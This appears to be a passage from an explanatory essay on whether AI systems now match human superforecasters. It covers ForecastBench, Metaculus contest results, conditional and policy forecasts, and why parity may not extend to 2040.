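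Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute compares forecasters who answered different questions by using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

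Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. Some ForecastBench questions come from such markets, and one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that reliably beat the market price they were given. The analysis corrects for the number of tests, because 527 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold could produce about 26 successes by luck. The two entrants that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, so the market questions are weak evidence of independent insight by either AI systems or superforecasters.

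Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus has teams of professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

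In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI victory that season only a 15 percent chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says that a year earlier he had thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

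Together, these results support rough parity between AI and human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but they don't show that AI is clearly better. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable for anyone. Alexander expects a decisive answer within about two years.

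### Why parity may not extend to 2040

The end of 2040 is more than 5,000 days away, much further than the forecasts in these contests reach. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

An outlook for 2040 also consists mostly of conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Cassi has since replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Sales are not evidence of accuracy, however, and the institute is preparing a better test.

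Policy questions are harder still, because they concern causes. Suppose growth is lower in countries that tax AI. The tax may have slowed growth, or governments may have introduced it because their economies were already weak. A conditional forecast can't separate these explanations unless it accounts for the state of the economy before the tax. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success in the game would be encouraging, though real economies are much more complicated.

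Both human and AI forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Their usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, works poorly when the rate is changing quickly. According to the institute's researchers, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve this, because the forecaster just raises its figures for every question about AI without working out the consequences.

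The forecast about colds has a related weakness. Its rationale was that halving them would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration", but such acceleration is one of the main things an outlook for 2040 has to consider. The other two forecasts were similar, but all three forecasters may have relied on the same medical history. It would be better to ask for separate probabilities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

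Questions about smaller events can provide some evidence of forecasting accuracy sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the risk of AI disasters. Harford reports that the models put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population by 2050 at less than 5 percent, while human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent. Nobody can score those figures for decades, but the dashboard also covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and these forecasts can show fairly soon whether the models' estimates are much too low or too high.

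For now, AI systems are best suited to finding base rates, drafting resolution criteria, looking for objections and updating short-term indicators every week. People should set and defend the weights for 2040. They should also check the sources, since language models drafted most of RAND's review and its researchers had to correct citations to nonexistent papers. Anyone combining AI forecasters should first select them by their record. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best systems together nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12 points per question behind.
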